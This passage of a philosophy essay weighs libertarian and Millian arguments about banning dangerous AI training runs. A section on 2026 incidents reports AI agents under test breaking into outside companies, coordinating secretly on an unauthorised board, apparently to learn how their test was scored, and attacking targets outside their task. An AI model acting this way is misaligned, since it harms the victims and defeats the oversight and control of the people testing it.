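The developer resembles the manufacturer with the dangerous process. It would lose a profitable project, but it could still sell its existing models, train smaller ones or go into another business, and its engineers could find other work. An engineer who loved building frontier models would lose something that money might not replace, but Handfield argues that Nozick must measure disadvantage by an objective standard and not by each person's tastes. His example is a vigilante who enjoys hunting down criminals. On Nozick's theory, an agency may stop him and offer ordinary police protection in return, without compensating him for the lost enjoyment.

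The developer also could not demand the billions it had hoped to earn. If it had announced the run only to extract a payment for cancelling it, its demand would be like that of the protection racket. Even if it sincerely wanted to train the model, people would be buying only safety from it. Its other products, which people might value highly, would stay on sale if the run were banned.

Investors would be worse off if the company's shares fell, but most people own no shares in a frontier developer, so losing them does not usually push anyone below the normal situation. A retired couple who had put their life savings into one company might have a better claim. Even so, the ban would forbid them only to finance the run, and the fall in the share price would be what ruined them. Nozick's principle covers people forbidden to act, and he does not say how far it extends to people who suffer indirectly.

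Users would probably have no claim to compensation if new training runs were banned. They would keep the services they already had. The ban would not stop them from doing anything risky, and going without newer chatbots would hardly disadvantage them compared with how people normally live.

Patients waiting for drugs that a future model might discover have far more at stake. On a strict reading, they are not owed anything either. Their illness, not the ban, puts them below the normal situation, and Nozick's theory gives nobody a right to have others invent a cure. A dying woman who pays for the training run herself, because she thinks it is her only chance, is a harder case. The ban stops her from doing something, and the disadvantage to her is the loss of her life. If people had to compensate her fully before stopping her, they could never stop her. Nozick's treatment of self-defence suggests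 that full compensation isn't required first. You could stop a man from firing a revolver at you even if he needed to fire it to live.

Her complaint is much stronger if the ban is too broad. Some AI systems search for drugs but lack the general abilities that make people worry about extinction. If such a system poses no serious risk, the chapter gives no reason to ban it, and compensating the patients would not repair the injustice.

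Broad bans would also put more people in the epileptic's position. If a government restricted everyone's access to powerful computer chips, it would interfere with scientists, film studios and people who play games, most of whom endanger nobody. Computing, like driving, is now an ordinary part of life, so the government would owe compensation to those it seriously disadvantaged. A ban confined to the few companies able to train frontier models would probably require very little compensation.

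Compensation might be easy to pay even if the total were large. If a ban caused $100 billion of genuine disadvantage and the 8 billion people it protected shared the cost equally, each would owe $12.50. Nozick regards the duty to compensate as a useful test, because people who would gain less from a ban than others would suffer from it will be unable or unwilling to pay, and so will not impose it. The test only works if people judge the danger correctly, since those who don't believe in the risk will not want to pay even $12.50 to remove it.

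### What is the normal situation?

These verdicts depend on a comparison with the normal situation, which Nozick never defines. He says he is not completely comfortable with a principle this vague. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, asks whether "normal" refers to the person's own society or to some measure of average well-being, and whether the standard drops when many poor people move in. He also asks what happens to someone who is already below the standard and takes a risk to reach it, which is the dying woman's position.

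The vagueness leads to strange results when people differ in wealth. Rabinowitz describes a manufacturing process that is dangerous enough to ban. The neighbours can stop a rich owner from using it without compensating him, but if they stop a group of poor people who pooled their money for an identical factory and need the process to escape poverty, they must pay the group enough to lift its members out of disadvantage. That would be very expensive, so the neighbours will probably put up with the danger until the factory has made its owners comfortable, and only then make them switch to the safer methods their rich competitors use. Yet the amount of risk you may impose on strangers surely doesn't depend on how much money you have.

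If this were applied to AI, a wealthy American company would have to cancel its training run without compensation, while a company in a poor country could demand a large sum if the same run were its only way out of poverty. The second company's poverty would not make the run any safer for the people it endangered.

Nozick gives a partial answer in a later chapter, where he discusses a community of subsistence farmers. He says that people too poor to compensate in full need only pay until they are as badly off as those they restrain. So a dangerous training run would not have to go ahead merely because nobody could afford to stop it. But Rabinowitz points out that this produces the opposite unfairness, because very poor people could move in next to an existing factory and have it closed without paying the owner anything, even if the closure ruined him.

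### Dangers that nobody creates alone

McKerlie's worry about people who each stay within a limit on risk but exceed it together is a more serious problem for AI. Nozick also saw this problem, and thought that banning all of their acts would be needlessly strict. Somebody therefore has to decide which acts may continue, but without a government nobody is entitled to decide. In Nozick's view, a protection agency can't, because it has only the rights its clients transferred to it, and no client had the right to choose which strangers may carry on. The risk-takers could agree among themselves to cut back, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others cut back.

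Rabinowitz shows how easily someone could exploit a risk threshold that applies to each owner separately. Suppose one man owns a group of factories that together endanger the people nearby, who tell him to reduce the danger or close. He sells each factory to a different buyer. The total danger is the same, but no single owner now creates enough of it to justify a ban, so the neighbours lose their protection. Similarly, if people may ban a 1% chance of extinction but not a 0.05% chance, a frontier AI developer planning twenty training runs at 0.05% each could avoid a ban by spinning them off into twenty separate firms.

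The same thing could happen across a border. In another of his examples, factories on one side of a lake pollute the territory on the other side, but no single factory does enough harm to be stopped. The people in that territory can collect damages for any harm they can trace, but they have no remedy for their fear.

Rabinowitz concludes that society needs public rules that limit the total risk and assign permissions within that limit, and that it should choose the rule-makers by a procedure such as democratic voting. He thinks even a minimal state could adopt this solution. For AI, it would resemble a licensing system with a cap on the combined danger from all developers. A strict libertarian will reply that a majority has no right to distribute permissions among people who never agreed to its authority. But it is hard to accept that the twenty firms may continue when the same theory would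 have justified stopping the one company they came from.

### The anarchist's objection

Individualist anarchists object to the principle of compensation. Roark, who argues their side, points out that it allows people to use force against someone who has violated nobody's rights. An epileptic who drives to the shop and gets home safely has not touched anyone. If she has a right to make the trip, then stopping her is wrong, and paying her $5,000 does not excuse it. If she has no such right, it is hard to see why anyone should pay her.

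Nozick foresaw this dilemma and thought it left out a possibility. People may have a right to forbid an activity only if they compensate those they stop, much as a walker may have a right to cross a farm only if he closes the gates. Conditional rights are coherent, but Nozick does not derive this one from a more basic principle, so an anarchist can ask what justifies it.

Roark also imagines a woman called Tina who appoints herself sheriff and announces that nobody within ten square miles may use force without her approval. She would violate her neighbours' rights if she enforced this rule on those who hadn't agreed to it. The anarchist sees no difference between Tina and a state, so he would say that a government AI regulator also violates rights when it enforces its rules on people who haven't agreed to them.

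The objection is most persuasive when the activity resembles the epileptic's drive. It is weaker when the activity resembles Russian roulette, because Roark accepts that people may use force to prevent an attack on their bodies, and Nozick permits stopping the roulette player on grounds of self-defence, not the principle of compensation. An anarchist could therefore allow people to stop a training run that was enough like Russian roulette. Roark complains that Nozick never says how great a threat must be before self-defence permits a pre-emptive strike. That question is especially hard to answer when a developer sincerely expects its model to be safe.

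## Is building a dangerous AI system an act of aggression?

In *The Right to Self-Defense*, a Mises Daily excerpt from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard insists that a threat justifies force only if it is "palpable, immediate, and direct" and takes the form of an overt act. He did not think the right to strike first depended on how great the threat was. A mugger who draws a gun and demands your wallet has committed an overt act, so you may resist before he fires. A man who gives you an angry look from across the street has not, however sure you are that he is about to attack.

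Rothbard wanted a strict test because almost anything can make a crime slightly more likely. Supporters of Prohibition argued that drinkers committed more crimes, so banning alcohol protected people and their property. By the same reasoning, he wrote, a government could force everyone to take vitamins, on the theory that people who lack them become irritable and irritable people break the law. When it is unclear whether aggression has begun, he put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force.

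An opponent of AI restrictions can easily extend this argument to conclude that if Prohibition was tyranny, so is a ban on training a model. Alcohol leads to some crimes, whereas no AI system has caused human extinction, and the fear that a future one might rests on a long chain of predictions.

### How much proof?

Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, made the test even harder to meet. He wanted courts to require proof beyond reasonable doubt in civil as well as criminal cases, because a defendant who loses either kind faces coercion. The plaintiff would also have to show a direct causal chain of the form "A hit B". Statistics would not be enough. Even the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers would not by itself prove that smoking caused anyone's illness. Low-level radiation constantly crosses everyone's property, but because nobody can sense it, a court could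 stop it only after proof that it harms particular people.

He concludes that all safety regulation is illegitimate. If a building collapses, the builder should pay the people it injures. But a building code also burdens builders whose buildings stand, and they have wronged no one. Requiring a licence to train frontier models would face the same objection, since it would restrict developers whose models never hurt anybody.

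The plaintiff would also struggle to collect evidence. Rothbard opposed forcing witnesses to testify, so nobody could make a developer's engineers reveal what they had seen in testing. Officials who acted without proof would do so at their own risk. Rothbard would excuse police officers who beat a suspect if the suspect turned out to be guilty, and treat them as criminals otherwise. An official who shut down a training run could almost never be vindicated, because the shutdown would prevent the disaster that might have proved him right.

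Rothbard considered the objection that waiting for an overt act exposes people to too much risk. He replied that life is always risky, and that letting people strike earlier would only move the risk onto innocent people whom nervous neighbours attack by mistake. He thought the law cannot reduce risk overall, because risk is subjective and one person's risk cannot be added to another's. This answer is reasonable when the danger comes from neighbours with guns, but much less convincing when the danger is extinction. Stopping a training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone would remove that danger for every person on earth, including the developer, who would lose money and some freedom. If everyone's risk falls, nobody has to add up risks across people. To dispute this, the developer would have to argue that the model would have protected people from other dangers.

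### Harm that depends on a later choice

Nozick also thought that people should tolerate some dangerous preparations, but for a different reason. He argued that a country may attack a neighbour that is about to invade, but not one that is merely getting stronger, even if strong countries often invade. In his view, the probability of invasion does not explain the difference. To show this, he imagined that the neighbour has a new device that will conquer the first country with some fixed probability and otherwise do nothing. Once the device's countdown has begun, the first country may attack to stop it even if the probability is only 5%, but it may not attack a neighbour that is merely arming and has the same 5% chance of invading later.

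Nozick's answer depends on whether the neighbour still has to decide to do wrong. Once the countdown is running, the neighbour has no further decision to make. A country that is arming must still choose to invade, and it may have good reasons to arm, such as its own defence. He therefore suggests that if an act will do harm only if someone later makes a major decision to do wrong, nobody may forbid it unless it is a planned step towards that wrong.

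He considers stricter versions, under which people may forbid only the last wrong decision needed for the harm to occur, or must wait until the last moment when that decision could be reversed. The loosest version lets them forbid any wrong decision, as well as dangerous acts that could cause harm without a further wrong decision. He doesn't choose among these, but even the loosest would not let them stop a company that was only buying chips and hiring engineers.

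One objection is that people who wait may become too weak to defend themselves. Nozick accepts that this could happen, but he thinks it is "not absurd" to hold that others must still leave a group alone if it is growing stronger for legitimate reasons and has not committed itself to any later wrong. This view would protect an AI company whose leaders might one day use a powerful model to seize control of a country, as long as they had not yet decided to. Many people would find that hard to accept, because once the leaders decided, it might be too late to stop them.

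### Misuse, negligence and loss of control

Nozick's principle applies differently depending on how a disaster comes about. If a customer uses a model to design a weapon, the harm depends on the customer's decision. Nozick compares cases like this to publishing the plans of bank alarm systems, which helps robbers but does no harm unless somebody decides to rob a bank. Rothbard goes further, holding that a speaker who urges a crowd to burn and loot is not responsible for what it does, and that carmakers are not responsible for the fumes from their customers' cars. He makes an exception for anyone who plans a crime with those who commit it, so a company that knowingly helped a murderer prepare an attack would share the guilt.

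Nozick rejects Rothbard's view of incitement. He says that one person's responsibility for a crime does not reduce another's, so a man who persuades someone to commit murder can be fully to blame even though the murderer is too. But this applies most clearly to someone who tries to bring about the crime, and a company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests is trying to prevent such crimes. On these principles, the danger of misuse gives people a strong reason to stop the criminal but only a weak reason to stop the company.

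Negligence is different because an unstable system released after too little testing can cause a disaster without anyone making another wrong decision. The company that releases it resembles the country that has started the countdown, and others may stop it if the probability of harm is high enough. The company could still argue that training a model is harmless if it is firmly committed to testing the finished model and releasing it only if it is safe. Nozick's principle seems to let such a company continue training, and people may forbid only a reckless release. This argument fails if the model could escape or do damage during training or testing.

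A system that acts against its makers' wishes raises the question of whether its behaviour counts as a later decision to do wrong. If the system is only a mechanism, the last decision was the developer's decision to run it. Nozick similarly thinks it might be legitimate to restrain dangerous people in advance to the extent that they cannot make decisions and are merely "mechanisms now set into operation". If the system is an agent that makes its own choices, the developer is more like a farmer whose cattle wander onto a neighbour's land than like the parent of a murderer, because parents don't own their children or choose their goals. Rothbard holds owners responsible for what their domesticated animals do, and a company that owns and operates an AI system seems at least as responsible for what the system does.

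### Before the blow lands

Rothbard and Mill both allow people to use force before anyone has been hurt, but this is harder to apply to AI because the harm may not be immediate. Suppose a man lights a fuse that will take ten years to reach a bomb under a town. The residents may surely put out the fuse today, because he has already acted and the bomb will go off without him doing anything else. If a training run could lead to catastrophe without another human decision, a delay of years before the catastrophe should not rule out using force to stop the run.

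But people can easily abuse the argument that it will soon be too late. Gordon (2014), in *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War*, reports that the legal scholar Richard Epstein used it to argue that the United States should strike immediately at groups such as ISIS. A libertarian who wants to stop a training run on these grounds needs to explain why the argument does not justify every war a government calls preventive. Rothbard's footnotes contain a possible limit. He quotes Benjamin Tucker, a nineteenth-century individualist anarchist, who opposed force in doubtful cases except when the need was "so imperative that we must use it to save ourselves". Rothbard cites the passage to support doing nothing when in doubt, but Tucker's exception seems to cover a credible threat of extinction.

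Rothbard's legal system also relies heavily on remedies after a harm has occurred. A builder pays if his building collapses, and the courts punish a police officer who beat an innocent man. Rothbard would let only victims or their heirs and assigns bring a case, and after human extinction none of them would be left. In *Imposed Risk Controversies*, Saner (1982) argues that paying damages afterwards is inadequate even for ordinary deaths.

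Saner does not want to ban every risk, and looks for a middle position by asking what people who respect one another could reasonably demand. He thinks they could not accept a 1 in 1,000 lifetime chance of serious injury from other people's activities, but that complaining about 1 in 100,000 would be unreasonable. The unclear cases lie around 1 in 10,000, which he converts into roughly 1 in a million a year. He concludes that people may stop an activity that exposes them to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year or more, and must tolerate one below 1 in 10 million a year. In between, the two sides should compromise. For example, a man whose neighbour stores explosives might pay part of the cost of a concrete box to keep them in.

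Saner also describes trucks carrying drums marked "toxic" into the woods on a farm above a region's drinking water. The farm's new owner politely refuses to explain and puts guard dogs on watch. The drums may be empty, so there may be no clear and present danger, but Saner asks whether the owner should at least have to explain. One could ask the same of a company that trains models in secret. Requiring it to reveal its test results would be much less coercive than a ban, although Rothbard would reject even that requirement.

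Rothbard would not accept a developer's defence that it means no harm. A man who fires blindfolded into a crowd is committing an overt act even if he hopes to miss. Rothbard discusses a storekeeper who, during a riot, shot a plain-clothes policeman who had come to help him, mistaking him for a rioter. The storekeeper was sincere and perhaps even reasonable, but Rothbard thought he should still be liable because he was the one who attacked. Rothbard adds that the policeman would have been entitled to shoot first in self-defence, so his theory permits force against someone who is about to harm another person by mistake.

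Rothbard's remaining objection concerns the burden of proof, and its force depends on what must be proved. Before a game of Russian roulette, nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt that the gun will fire. But anyone who opens the cylinder can prove that one of its six chambers is loaded, and that should be enough to stop the game. A libertarian could likewise require proof that a developer was imposing a serious risk, without requiring proof of a future catastrophe. That risk is harder to prove for an AI system, because no one can determine the odds of catastrophe by inspecting it.

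### What do people think the risk is?

In 2023, the largest survey on existential risk from AI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), polled 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some gave very high figures. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

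Newer surveys report higher estimates but cover much less representative groups. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who consider the risk negligible are unlikely to work in that field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard before the event. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question they were asked added a qualification about AI advancing "unimpeded", so the difference from the 2023 survey does not show that researchers have become more worried.

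Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates that range from those of the computer scientists Yann LeCun (less than 0.01%) to Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%). Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, gives 10–20%. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for any permanent loss of control.

These numbers cover most of Saner's scale. Spread evenly over a century, the researchers' median of 5% is 1 in 2,000 a year, fifty times the level at which he would let people stop an activity. LeCun's upper limit comes to 1 in a million a year, which is a borderline case. But Saner wanted objective standards, and in his examples an engineer or insurance appraiser estimates the risk. Engineers can use records of buildings that fell in earthquakes, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes.

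The surveys also don't show that any one company's training run exceeds a limit, because they cover all future AI from every developer and count disempowerment as well as death. A researcher who answers 5% may think that a model now in training has almost no chance of killing anyone. The surveys are still good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss as a fantasy like the vitamin theory of crime.

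### The break-ins of 2026

Events in 2026 provided more direct evidence, though of lesser wrongs. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI's technical report says the company discovered its agents' likely role on 20 July.

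Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had the same problem. Its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

A libertarian should easily classify these break-ins as aggression, because using someone's computers without permission is a boundary crossing. The crossing had already happened, so the classification requires no speculation. Under Rothbard's strict liability, whoever ran the agents would have to pay for the damage, whatever they had intended. But Rothbard would want to identify the individuals responsible, because he denied that a corporation can act.

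The break-ins also weaken the argument that training and testing are harmless and that only a reckless release needs restraint. They happened during testing, and nobody had to decide to attack Hugging Face after the test began. One could still blame the test's designers for asking the agents to practise hacking and failing to contain them, but their fault would be negligence, which Nozick's principle already allows others to prevent.

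These break-ins provide little evidence about how likely such agents are to acquire the means to destroy humanity. An AI system can break into a company without being able to kill anyone or resist being switched off, and OpenAI did move to contain its agents once it discovered what they had done. The incident does support one part of the case for worry, that large numbers of agents can work together in ways their makers neither planned nor noticed.

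Developers also rate the dangers of their own models, often in documents called system cards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the level above "High", for cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These ratings measure a model's capabilities, not the probability that it will cause a disaster. Much of the danger they describe comes from misuse, the case in which Rothbard and Nozick are least willing to restrain the developer. The ratings matter more to someone who thinks that recklessness requires knowledge of the risk, since a company that has rated its own model "Critical" cannot claim that it was unaware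 of the danger.

Repeated tests can help estimate how likely an AI system is to cause some kinds of harm. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, from The Next Web (September 2026), describes experiments by Britain's AI Security Institute on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were entirely simulated. Results like these could help a court decide whether a system is likely to break into other people's computers. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction by repeating an experiment, so anyone who wants to stop a developer on that ground will have to rely on theory and expert judgement, and Rothbard would not accept either as proof.

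## What does Mill's harm principle say about unlikely but total harm?

Mill's harm principle permits coercion only to prevent harm to others, but in the last chapter of *On Liberty* he says that "damage, or probability of damage" to other people's interests can justify interference. The state can therefore act before anyone is hurt, and without proof that anyone will be. It also does not have to settle whether exposing someone to a risk itself harms them, a question the philosopher Joseph Bowen discusses.

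For Mill, harm to others does not always justify interference. Anyone who wins a competitive examination or succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's loss, and Mill would protect the losers only against force, fraud and treachery. On this view, an illustrator who loses her work to an AI system has no right to have the system banned, however much she suffers. Mill writes in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* that once an act harms others, society has jurisdiction over it, and whether interfering would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion".

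Mill's clearest statement about risk is in the same chapter. He would not punish a man simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. He concludes that any case with "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public belongs to morality or law rather than liberty. The policeman might finish his shift without meeting a criminal, so a risk can be definite even when the harm is far from certain.

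Mill contrasts such cases with vaguer injuries to society, in which someone breaks no particular duty and does not perceptibly hurt anyone else. He thinks society "can afford to bear" these for the sake of freedom. A developer could claim that predictions of extinction are just as vague. But if the predictions are right, Mill's reason for tolerance doesn't apply, because society would not survive the harm.

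*On Liberty* is one of the usual justifications for quarantine, according to *Where the public health principles meet the individual*, even though the people confined are only potentially infected. Quarantine also reveals an ambiguity in the harm principle. Duff and Marshall (2015) argue in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* that theorists have slid between two different principles under that name. One permits the state to restrict conduct that is itself harmful or dangerous, while the other permits it to restrict any conduct if doing so would prevent harm. The narrower principle, which is the only one libertarians can accept, would cover a company training a dangerous model. The broader one might also cover a film studio whose computer chips somebody could steal to train one.

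### Poisons and bridges

Mill gave businesses less protection than many libertarians would. Selling to the public affects other people, so Mill regarded trade as a social act that society may control. He supported free trade because it makes goods cheap and good, and said this argument was separate from his argument for individual liberty. A safety rule for training runs might be foolish, but it would therefore not violate the liberty his essay defends. He objected more strongly to laws that make a product hard to obtain, because they restrict the buyer. By that reasoning, a chatbot's users have a better complaint against a ban than the company that makes it.

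Mill's discussion of poisons shows how he would regulate a dangerous product. If people used poison only for murder, the state could rightly ban it, but a ban would also prevent innocent uses. So Mill would require a warning label, since no buyer can want to be unaware that the bottle contains poison. He would also let the state make sellers record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a witness. These rules would hardly trouble an honest customer, but they would make it much harder for a murderer to escape detection. Mill rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would always make poison expensive to obtain for legitimate uses, and sometimes impossible.

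For AI, the label might be a published account of a model's dangerous abilities, and the register a record of who buys access to them. Requiring every user to obtain a licence would be more like requiring a doctor's certificate. The label and the register are milder than a licence and would work best against ordinary criminals. A register deters a poisoner who fears the police, but it would not deter someone willing to die in the catastrophe he causes, and it would not help if a system escaped during testing, before anyone had bought access to it.

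Mill allowed stricter measures against people who had already caused trouble. If a man had a conviction for drunken violence, the law could punish him merely for getting drunk again. The state could also reserve licences to sell alcohol for respectable people, and withdraw the licence of a publican whose negligence repeatedly led to breaches of the peace. A developer whose agents had broken into another company's computers would be an obvious candidate for similar treatment. But Mill would not let the state limit the number of pubs just to make drinking harder, because that would treat adults as children. On his view, the state also could not use licences for AI developers as a disguised way to discourage people from using chatbots.

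Mill also warned that governments can abuse their power to prevent crime far more easily than their power to punish it. Almost any legitimate freedom makes some offence easier, so officials can find a pretext for restricting nearly anything. Rothbard raised the same worry, using vitamins and Prohibition as examples. He rejected preventive regulation altogether, whereas Mill looked for precautions that would interfere with freedom as little as possible.

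Someone who opposes even those precautions might cite Mill's example of an unsafe bridge to argue that governments should publish warnings about AI and leave the choice to individuals. Mill says that anyone may pull a man back from a bridge that is certain to collapse if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, others should warn him and let him decide whether to cross. But Mill's rule applies to people who risk only themselves, and a company that trains a dangerous model endangers everyone, including those who heeded the warning.

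### Feinberg's rules

Mill did not say how probable a harm must be before the state may act. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to fill this gap in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. Its first volume, *Harm to Others* (1984), offers "mediating maxims" for applying the harm principle to difficult cases. Feinberg's later synopsis, in *Harm to Self* (1986), defines the relevant kind of harm as a setback to someone's interests that also violates her rights, so an injury she consented to does not count. His chapter *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* extends the principle to "the unreasonable risk of harm".

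Two of his rules determine when a risk is unreasonable. The graver a possible harm, the less probable it has to be to justify coercion. And the more valuable the risky conduct, the more risk other people must tolerate. One can write the rules as a comparison, in which coercion is justified only if

*p* × *M* > *V*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *M* is its magnitude and *V* is the value that would be lost by preventing the conduct. Feinberg would have distrusted this formula. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, quotes him as saying that legislators must compare interests by their "own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas". Still, the formula makes it easier to see what the rules imply.

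Suppose some hospitals want an AI system to read scans. The system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would kill 50 patients before anyone noticed, but it can be expected to save 500 others by finding tumours early. The expected harm is 5 deaths, so the state should allow the system. Now suppose a company wants to train a frontier model that has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and can be expected to save 10 million lives by speeding up medical research. The expected harm is 80 million deaths, eight times the benefit, so the state may stop the company. The disaster is a tenth as likely as the hospitals' flaw, but it would kill so many more people that the expected harm outweighs the benefit.

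With these figures, the state could justifiably stop the training run only if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 800. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI fall on both sides of that number, so people who accept Feinberg's rules can still disagree about what the state should do.

The rules can also justify a delay when they don't justify a ban. If the model were expected to save 100 million lives instead of 10 million, its value would exceed the expected harm and a ban would fail the test. But suppose that another year of safety work would halve the risk, while 5 million people would die because new medicines arrived later. Requiring the extra year would prevent 40 million expected deaths, eight times as many as would die because of the delay. This agrees with Mill's preference for regulating a dangerous product before forbidding it.

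Feinberg argued that the law may punish people who refuse to carry out an easy rescue, and that this is consistent with the harm principle because failing to act can itself cause harm. On this view, a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a rival's model might have a legal duty to report it. Nozick would object that the company owes the people at risk no such help unless it has agreed to provide it.

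### When almost any probability will do

The same arithmetic has alarming results when the probability is tiny. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people is eight expected deaths. An app that suggests recipes saves hardly any lives, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it causing extinction would be enough to ban it. Anyone can invent a scenario in which the app causes extinction, and nobody can prove that the chance is smaller than one in a billion.

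Treating extinction as infinitely bad would make the problem worse, because any probability above zero would then outweigh every finite benefit. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming absurdly demanding or irrelevant to decisions. Feinberg's rules do not require infinite weights, but eight billion lives are enough to outweigh most everyday benefits.

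A government could easily misuse this reasoning, as an earlier debate about social collapse shows. In the 1960s, the British judge Patrick Devlin argued that the law may enforce sexual morality because immorality could cause society to disintegrate. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that Devlin had produced no evidence. As Harcourt recounts, Hart thought the claim deserved no more respect than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. But a legislator who simply multiplied probability by magnitude would need little evidence. He could justify imprisoning men for homosexuality by claiming that even a one-in-a-million chance of social collapse was too great.

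Hart's reply suggests that a claim of harm should meet some minimum standard of evidence before anyone uses it to calculate expected harm. European Union courts have tried to set such a minimum through the precautionary principle. As *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it, governments may restrict a product when studies of its danger are inconclusive but real harm to public health remains likely if the danger materialises. The restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory. In one case, the court declined to find that a national law on trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, went too far, although it was difficult to establish how much exposure was seriously dangerous. The paper argues that the principle would help states justify restrictions on AI products that could cause irreversible damage.

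The solvent case is an imperfect precedent because the court could consult medical research on people's exposure to the chemical, and nobody has comparable data on extinction. But the evidence about AI is better than Devlin's. AI agents have already broken into companies that nobody told them to attack, whereas Devlin never clearly explained how private immorality would cause society to collapse.

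Requiring a minimum of evidence would exclude the recipe app, but not a tiny risk that scientists had firmly established. Suppose physicists proved that an experiment had a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the earth, or 800 expected deaths. It seems reasonable to ban the experiment if it would only satisfy their curiosity, and to allow it if it would lead to a vaccine that saved millions. Feinberg's rules support both judgments. The absurdity in the case of the app seems to come mainly from treating an invented number as a measured one.

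Defenders of AI can answer a tiny chance that a model will destroy humanity by citing a tiny chance that it will save humanity, perhaps by stopping an engineered plague. When both probabilities are guesses, neither is much of a reason to act, and the decision should rest on the ordinary costs and benefits.

When the probabilities are larger, the risks of allowing and blocking a model need not cancel out. Suppose other dangers give humanity a 2% chance of extinction this century, and a new model would halve that chance but add a 1% risk of its own. The total would still be about 2%, so extinction risk would give the state no reason to allow or block the model. But if a slower project could provide the same protection and add only 0.1%, the state would have a good reason to insist on it, unless the other dangers were likely to arrive before it was finished.

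The last reply appeals to Mill's presumption in favour of liberty. Mill held that "all restraint, quâ restraint, is an evil", even when it achieves its purpose. One could therefore add a term, *L*, for the harm of restraint, so that coercion requires *p* × *M* > *V* + *L*. This makes little difference, because even if restraining a company were as bad as 1,000 deaths, *L* would offset only a 1 in 8 million chance of extinction.

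The presumption is more useful as a burden of proof, which requires anyone who wants to coerce a developer to provide evidence of the danger and use the mildest measure that would work. That burden rules out banning the recipe app and favours labels and tests over bans. It would not protect a developer if the evidence of a serious risk were strong and no milder measure would reduce it.

### Does the harm principle still decide anything?

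Harcourt cites several campaigns to argue that the harm principle has collapsed because everyone has adopted it. When fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted in November 1998 to close their liquor stores and bars, the mayor talked about home values and children, not the immorality of drinking. New York's mayor defended his campaign against graffiti and begging by claiming that minor disorder led to murder. Campaigners for drug reform, who had once called marijuana use a victimless crime, now argued that the war on drugs itself did harm.

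The principle used to exclude some laws by requiring their supporters to show that the conduct harmed someone. Harcourt argues that once both sides can point to a serious harm, it excludes almost nothing and gives no guidance on which harm is worse. He acknowledges that Feinberg's maxims deal with probability and minor harms, but thinks they still leave the final comparison to the legislator. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, would abandon the principle because it gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) argues that when conduct might harm other people, a requirement of harm cannot distinguish good risks from bad ones.

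Harcourt's description fits the dispute over AI quite well. People who want to restrain developers cite the danger of extinction, and their opponents cite patients who would die waiting for new medicines. Both count as harms under the harm principle, but it provides no way to decide which should prevail. Appealing to Mill's love of liberty doesn't settle the matter either. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for AI policymakers, associates Mill with freedom from coercion and says that discussions of responsible AI focus too heavily on risk, but it also denies that companies' self-regulation is enough.

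But Harcourt was mainly concerned with activities such as drinking, prostitution and pornography, where liberals had hoped to show that the state should not interfere at all. The death of everyone on earth is clearly a harm. The dispute is about how likely it is and what people would have to give up to prevent it, and Mill never claimed that his principle could settle those questions.

The collapse Harcourt describes matters more for other parts of AI policy than for existential risk. Mill would not let the state stop an adult from falling in love with a chatbot merely because the neighbours found it degrading. If Harcourt is right, the neighbours will soon claim harm instead, for example by arguing that such relationships lower birth rates.

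## May rights be overridden to prevent a catastrophe?

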